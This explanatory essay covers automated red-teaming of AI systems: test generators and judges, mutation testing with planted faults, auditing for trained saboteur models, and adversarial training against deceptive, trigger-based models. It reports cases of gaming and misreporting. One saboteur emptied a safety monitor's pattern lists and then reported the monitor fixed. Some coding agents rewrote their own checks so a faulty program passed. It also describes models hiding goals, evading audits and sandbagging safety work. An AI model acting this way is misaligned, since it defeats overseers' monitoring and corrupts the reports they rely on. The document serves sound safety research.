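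These are the views of four people in one industry, who have an obvious interest in keeping such work. But they did not ask to write or read every test themselves. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one said, which for all four included checking the generator and the judge. They wanted to know when someone had last updated the generator's attack strategies, why it had suggested a particular test and whether its suggestions had become repetitive. These checks need their own standards, but without the checks, a change in the results is hard to interpret. If fewer attacks succeed against a new version of the shopping assistant, the assistant may have improved, or somebody may have changed the judge.

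## Does choosing the generator's criteria raise the same problem again?

People who check a generator and its judge also need a standard, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose the booking assistant no longer gives false confirmations, but now recommends the airline's most expensive ticket even when a cheaper one would suit the customer just as well. The tester's criterion still rewards only false confirmations. The generator could write thousands of conversations that end in a needlessly expensive ticket, and the tester's program would discard them all.

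The example points to a more general argument:

1. A generator reliably finds only what its criterion rewards.
2. The criterion says what counts as a failure worth finding.
3. Saying that correctly is as hard as saying what the target should do.

If all three claims are true, automation moves the specification problem from the test inputs to the criterion. The tester no longer has to think of inputs, but still has to put the same understanding of good and bad behaviour into the criterion. Having another program choose the criterion would lead to a regress, because that program would need a criterion too.

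Let *F* be the set of conversations that people would call failures after careful thought, and *C* the set that the criterion rewards. Conversations in *C* but not in *F* are false alarms, and those in *F* but not in *C* are omissions. A faster generator covers more of *C* in the same time, but bringing *C* closer to *F* requires knowledge of *F*. A complete description of *F* would be a large part of a complete specification.

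### Finding what nobody asked for

Generators do find faults that nobody rewarded them for finding. For example, Perez and colleagues did not steer Gopher's first 500,000 questions toward failures, yet some of them drew offensive replies from the chatbot being tested. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that searches more broadly, holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looking for anything concerning. It brought out a behavior that few testers would have put on a list of faults, the "spiritual bliss" state of the Claude 4 models, in which long, open-ended conversations drift into spiritual language.

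A classifier for offensive language or a person reading transcripts still had to pick these cases out. The variety of cases a language model generates is also uneven, because it depends on the model's tendencies and on the instructions people give it. In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 try to identify each model's behaviour. In some runs the agent could also read summaries of conversations that Petri had generated from 106 standard seed instructions, which largely concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

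| Hidden behaviour | Found by the agent alone | Found with Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% of runs | 30.9% of runs |

Petri's longer conversations exposed the agreeable models, which the agent had often missed with its own questions. But agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to follow up on Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

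The first claim therefore holds because it includes the word "reliably". A tester can hope that a generator will find the expensive tickets by chance, but if it doesn't, that is hardly evidence that the assistant's recommendations are sound.

### Leaving the criterion loose

The tester might also leave failure undefined, reward anything that looks odd, and let people sort the results. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which this worked well. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two others without this training. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

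One of Petri's most useful scores was for unprompted bizarre behaviour, a category that does not mention sabotage. The researcher read the transcripts that scored highest on it and found many that were incriminating. In one, a saboteur was supposed to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns so that they were always empty, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

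Even a loose criterion determines which transcripts people see. Reading 2,100 transcripts at three minutes each would take 105 hours, so a reviewer with two hours must rely on the scores to choose which ones to read. Petri's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored almost all the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but the averages hid them because all five models also misbehaved erratically in ways unrelated to sabotage.

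False alarms are also easier to correct than omissions. A reviewer can discover a false alarm by opening a transcript and finding nothing wrong, but the evidence of an omission is in a transcript that nobody opened or a conversation that nobody generated. Treutlein and colleagues mention that one method of questioning made a saboteur state its goal, but the reviewer did not come across that method during the trial. They could count this as a miss only because they had trained the saboteur themselves. A search for oddity could also miss the expensive tickets, since a polite recommendation of a costly flight isn't odd.

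### Recognising a failure without a rule for it

The third claim is the easiest to doubt. People often recognise a failure that they could not have defined beforehand. This is also why their criteria drift as they read. A customer who sees both tickets will know that the expensive one was a poor suggestion, even if nobody at the airline could write a rule for when a higher price is justified.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard it is to turn a written requirement into a reliable check. The researchers gave four coding agents a requirement, a program that met it and the surrounding code. Each agent had to write scenarios to run and, separately, checks to decide whether the results met the requirement. The researchers then applied the checks to the original program, a faulty version that broke the requirement, and versions that differed from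 the original only in ways the requirement allowed. They called an agent's checks faithful if they rejected the faulty version and accepted all the others.

| Agent's model | Rejects the faulty program | Rejects an acceptable program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

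Finding the right scenario to test was the smaller part of the problem. Poor scenarios explained at most 33% to 42% of failures, depending on the agent. When the researchers supplied scenarios known to expose the fault, the checks that Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written still missed about three quarters of the faults they had missed before. Many other checks failed because they enforced conditions that were not in the requirement.

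Two of the researchers also reviewed 50 of the tasks by hand, and agreed on 94.7% of their judgements about whether a given program broke the requirement. This can be compared only loosely with the models' results, because the reviewers were human experts. But it fits the idea that judging one finished case is easier than writing a check that judges every case correctly.

That advantage shrinks once a search produces more cases than people can look at. Somebody then has to write a rule or set up a model judge to recognise failures, which again requires the content of the specification. Haeri and Ghelichi tested the effect of this content separately from how a generator organises its work. When the generator planned its tests case by case without seeing the specification, it caught 2 of 30 buggy programs. When it read the specification as an ordinary paragraph, it caught 27, nearly as many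 as with the list of rules described earlier. Eight independent sets of tests written without the specification caught far fewer, even when combined.

An agent can also fail to recognize a behavior when the evidence is explicit. One model in *AuditBench* became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent mistook it for flattery.

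So the third claim holds for a criterion that must catch every kind of failure without anyone reading the results, but not in general. A partial criterion can be much easier to write than a full specification. For example, "never confirm a seat that the database does not show" takes one line, while specifying good advice about tickets might take a manual. Regret and disagreement also need only part of a specification. Automation can therefore save a lot of specification work for faults that a partial criterion describes, but not for other faults.

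### Planting faults to test the generator

Nobody can list all of *F*, but a tester can add known members to it by building a fault into a copy of the target and checking whether the generator finds it. Software engineers call this mutation testing. The altered copy is a *mutant*, and a test *kills* a mutant if it fails when run on it. The quality of a set of tests is then

mutation score = mutants killed by valid tests / all mutants

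where a valid test is one that the unaltered program passes. Without this condition, a test that failed every program would get a perfect score.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) applied the method to 165 open-source programs, with an average of 74 mutants each. Every mutant broke one requirement of a detailed written specification. Coding agents wrote a full set of tests from the specification, without seeing the program. In a separate task, they wrote the program itself from the same specification.

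| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Existing tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |

The stronger models used the specification to build programs that passed more than 90% of the existing tests, but the tests they wrote missed almost half or more of the planted faults. Unclear requirements do not explain the missed faults. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

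Some tests missed mutants because of the input they used, and others because of how they checked the output. One program should search every file the user names, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol's corresponding test supplied only one file. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Claude Opus 5's test asked for the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

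Researchers have begun to test generators for AI targets in the same way. In one such test, described earlier, Bloom succeeded with nine of ten odd traits. Bloom worked from the same description that had instructed the target, so it started with an exact description of what to look for. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, hid the target's instructions from the auditor and the judge.

In 2025, Anthropic tested three agents, each with a different amount of guidance. The evaluation agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The broad search agent was not told which behaviours to look for. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many doubtful transcripts for people to review. The third agent investigated a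 model that Anthropic had trained to hide a goal. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. Pooling the findings of many such agents raised the success rate to 42%.

| Generator | What it knew about the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, in Gupta and colleagues | The text that had planted it | 9 of 10 traits separated |
| Evaluation agent, from Anthropic | A description of the behaviour | Worked in 88% of runs |
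| Claude Opus 5, in Egashira and colleagues | The full specification, but not the broken requirement | 55.5% of mutants killed |
| Broad search agent, from Anthropic | No description | 7 of 10 behaviours found, with people reviewing |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, in Sheshadri and colleagues | No description | 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool |

These results come from different faults and scoring methods, so the order of the rows is weak evidence by itself. Still, the two generators that were given the behaviour to look for did best, as the first claim in the argument predicts. The best tool in the last row used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, so more variety helped even without a description of the fault.

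Planted faults also make such trials repeatable. Anthropic can start a hundred copies of an agent from the same point and measure whether a new tool helps them, which is impossible with people because they can't take the same test again once they have learned the answer.

### Who chooses the faults

A high score on planted faults shows that the generator can find faults of the kind somebody planted. Suppose the tester plants 10 faults in the booking assistant, and the generator finds 9 of them and 18 real faults. The tester cannot tell from these results whether the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. If they are, 18 is about 90% of the real faults, and about 2 remain. If they are only half as easy to find, 18 is about 45%, and about 22 remain.

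The way people plant a fault can matter as much as the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on example conversations showing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The auditing agent's success rate, averaged over all its tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group (documents and the weaker method) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger method). In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation alone. A researcher who had planted behaviours only the easy way could have recommended tools that make a harder audit worse. Even the hardest group may be unrealistically easy, because such narrow training leaves traces that a fault arising in ordinary training might not.

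A program that plants faults also needs guidance about which faults to plant. Egashira and colleagues had an agent create their mutants, which are programs with planted faults. Without further instructions, the agent sometimes copied values from an existing test into the fault. One mutant, for example, failed only when the user entered three particular website names. A test that used other names would miss this fault, even if it covered the requirement well. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the underlying logic, and removed the remaining artificial cases in a partly manual review. They caution that the mutants still may not resemble the faults of real software.

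Every mutant broke a written requirement, so the scores cannot reflect faults the specification never mentions. The tester who never thought about expensive tickets would not create a faulty assistant that recommends them. Planted faults are a good test of whether a generator finds what its criterion describes, but they cannot show that the criterion describes enough. Customer complaints and past incidents are better for checking this because they do not depend on what the tester thought of, although they cover only failures someone has already noticed.

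### Inputs that no generator can write

AI alignment researchers faced a version of this problem before language models could write tests well. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, discussed how to prevent a powerful AI system from ever failing catastrophically. Good average performance is not enough, since one failure could do irreversible damage. One of his proposals was adversarial training, in which a generator searches for inputs on which the system fails and developers train the system on those inputs. When the generator stops finding them, the developers hope that none remain.

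Christiano's main worry was that a search always misses something. If a generator needs 2ᴺ seconds to find the *N*th failure, it finds the 20th in about 12 days, the 25th in about a year and the 30th in 34 years. Running it a thousand times faster would reveal only about ten more failures in the same time, and situations that no generator had tried would keep arising.

Christiano was more hopeful about the criterion. A proof that a system never fails would need a specification covering every possible input, which he thought looked close to fatal for proofs on their own. Adversarial training needs only an overseer that can recognise a catastrophic response from the input and output. He thought this was realistic if the overseer is much more capable than the system under test. He also limited the goal to preventing failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful,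 leaving out honest mistakes.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger developed these ideas, with Christiano's guidance, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The paper's criterion is *acceptability*. People can be satisfied with a system that always behaves acceptably and also does well on average. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. The criterion is deliberately partial so that it is easier to state than everything people want from the system.

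Hubinger first calculates how much reassurance ordinary testing gives. Suppose a system passes *n* tests drawn from the same distribution as its real use, and that before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The probability of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is then

*m*/(*m* + *n* + 1)

If the booking assistant has passed 10,000 such tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in its next 100 conversations, about 50% in its next 10,000, and about 99% in its next million. So passing tests gives strong reassurance only when the tests greatly outnumber the uses that follow.

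The formula fails completely if the system can tell tests from real use. Hubinger imagines a system that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. The system could check the factors with a single multiplication, but a generator could not include them in a test without first factoring the number, which nobody had managed to do. He also gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody in 2019 knew whether such a proof existed, so a tester could not even show that the trigger was possible. If somebody later published the factors or a proof, the trigger could turn up in ordinary use.

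Relaxed adversarial training gives the generator an easier job. It may describe a kind of input without producing an example, and an overseer then examines the system's internal workings to judge how it would respond. The estimate for a description *α* is

P(failure in use) ≈ P(*α*) × P(failure | *α*)

and the generator looks for the description that makes this product largest. Suppose *α* is "the message contains the factors of RSA-2048", that one real message in a billion will contain them, and that the overseer is sure the system would then misbehave. The product is one in a billion. The true failure rate cannot be lower than this, but it can be much higher if other kinds of input also cause failures.

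The overseer still needs a criterion for what is unacceptable, and Hubinger assumes that this criterion is clear enough for a model to learn. Most of the difficulty now lies in reading the system's internal workings. Hubinger concluded that the approach has little chance of success without good methods for this. An overseer that cannot see what a system would do should stay uncertain and refuse to approve it.

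Later experiments tried more modest versions. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a text-writing task to study adversarial training, and built a tool to help the participants. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that adversarial training struggles to fix failures unlike the attacks it uses. Their method searches for changes to the model's internal activity instead of its input. These changes might reproduce the effect of an input that nobody can write, but the method still needs a way to decide which outputs are bad.

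### The generator's own dispositions

In Hubinger's proposal, the generator and the overseer are both built from the system they examine, so if that system is untrustworthy, they may be too. He suggested building the overseer from an earlier version of the system that people already trust, and having people take part in its decisions, at least at first.

The same worry applies to any language model that writes tests, because training may have given it tendencies that the tester does not know about. Writing tests for AI models is often safety research, and a generator that tended to work less hard on such research might write weaker tests for some behaviours and describe them as thorough. The tester would then see few failures, as they would if the target were safe. An open refusal does much less harm because the tester can see it. When OpenAI's safeguards stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from running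 some of Slater and colleagues' audits, the researchers could leave those audits out of their analysis.

A generator's habits can also distort tests when the generator shows no sign of reluctance. Zhong and colleagues repeated their experiment on 100 tasks, but gave the agents the faulty program as the example to work from. The agents had instructions to follow the written requirement if the two conflicted.

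| Agent's model | Rejects the faulty program: shown the correct one → shown the faulty one | Rejects the correct program: shown the correct one → shown the faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% |

The models responded differently when their own checks rejected the program they were given. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them, so their tests often missed the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually treated the program as wrong. These two caught about as many faults as before, but their checks included extra requirements that the correct program did not meet. A developer who asks a model to write tests for existing code could get either result, depending on the model.

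Planted faults can help reveal both kinds of disposition. A tester could give a generator the same set of mutants twice, describing the task once as ordinary software testing and once as safety research, and compare the scores. This would detect a generator that tries less hard under one description, but not one that recognises the comparison and behaves consistently until it ends.

### Where the regress could stop

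Testers can learn something from a test without a complete specification. But they have to stop asking for further justification at some point, and there are several proposals for where that point should be.

One response is to stop at **human judgement**. A person looks at the case and decides, without deriving the verdict from a rule. This assumes that the generator shows the person the right cases and that the person can tell good behaviour from bad. Both assumptions held in Treutlein and colleagues' trial, where the reviewer was a researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits and the sabotage was obvious. They are less likely to hold for a long scientific analysis that few people could check. Reasonable people may also disagree about a case, and then someone has to decide whose judgement counts.

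Another is **mutual revision**, in which people use their criteria to judge cases and use surprising cases to correct the criteria. Philosophers call a similar process reflective equilibrium. Egashira and colleagues automated a form of it to prepare their specifications. Agents wrote programs and tests from a draft, and a model attributed each failure to the agent's work or to the draft. Another agent then corrected the faulty parts of the draft. The process stopped when the draft caused fewer than 5% of failures among the generated tests. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the revised specifications and 4.0% with the developers' own documentation.

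Mutual revision works only if somebody can tell whether the case or the criterion is wrong. Egashira and colleagues could decide by checking how the existing program behaved, although any bugs in it could then become part of the specification. A new booking assistant has no existing program to check. Zhong and colleagues' experiment with faulty examples suggests that current models are poor at making this decision. People can also get it wrong if they relax a criterion only because they are used to seeing it broken.

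A tester could also use **several independent criteria**, so that one catches what another misses, but it is difficult to make them independent. Three of the models in *TestSuiteBench* killed 54%, 38% and 38% of the mutants. If their misses had been independent, their tests together would have killed about 82%, but they killed only 59%. The models all worked to the same instructions, so criteria that reward different things might overlap less. In *AuditBench*, Petri's seed instructions and the agent's own questions were good at exposing different behaviours. But the agent did worse overall when it could read Petri's results, because it stopped exploring for itself. It therefore makes sense to run the searches separately and combine only their findings. Combining criteria will not help with the expensive tickets if every criterion ignores price.

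The last proposal is **AI-assisted human oversight**. Models search, summarise and point out what matters, and people make the final decision. This extends human judgement to cases that people could not find or understand alone, but it assumes that the assistant is honest and that the target cannot fool it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the target is more likely to fool the assistant if developers train the target on the assistant's verdicts, because the target then gains from the assistant's mistakes. The risk also rises if the target understands its situation, and it depends on how capable the target is. The risk is lower if the target's training does not depend on the assistant's output, as with a tool that only inspects the target's internal workings.

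Keeping some judges and inspection methods out of training is therefore sensible. Christiano similarly warned that if developers repeatedly train away the problems they find by reading a model's internal workings, they may be left with the problems their method cannot find. He thought that unless they had great confidence in the method, they should treat finding even one potentially catastrophic problem as a near miss and rethink the project.

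Testers can check AI-assisted oversight by planting faults and measuring how well people and AI models find them together. In a trial of this kind by Treutlein and colleagues, people and AI working together caught all three saboteur models, while Petri alone had exposed one. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide their sabotage. They propose harder trials with models that conceal their sabotage or behave well whenever they recognise an audit.
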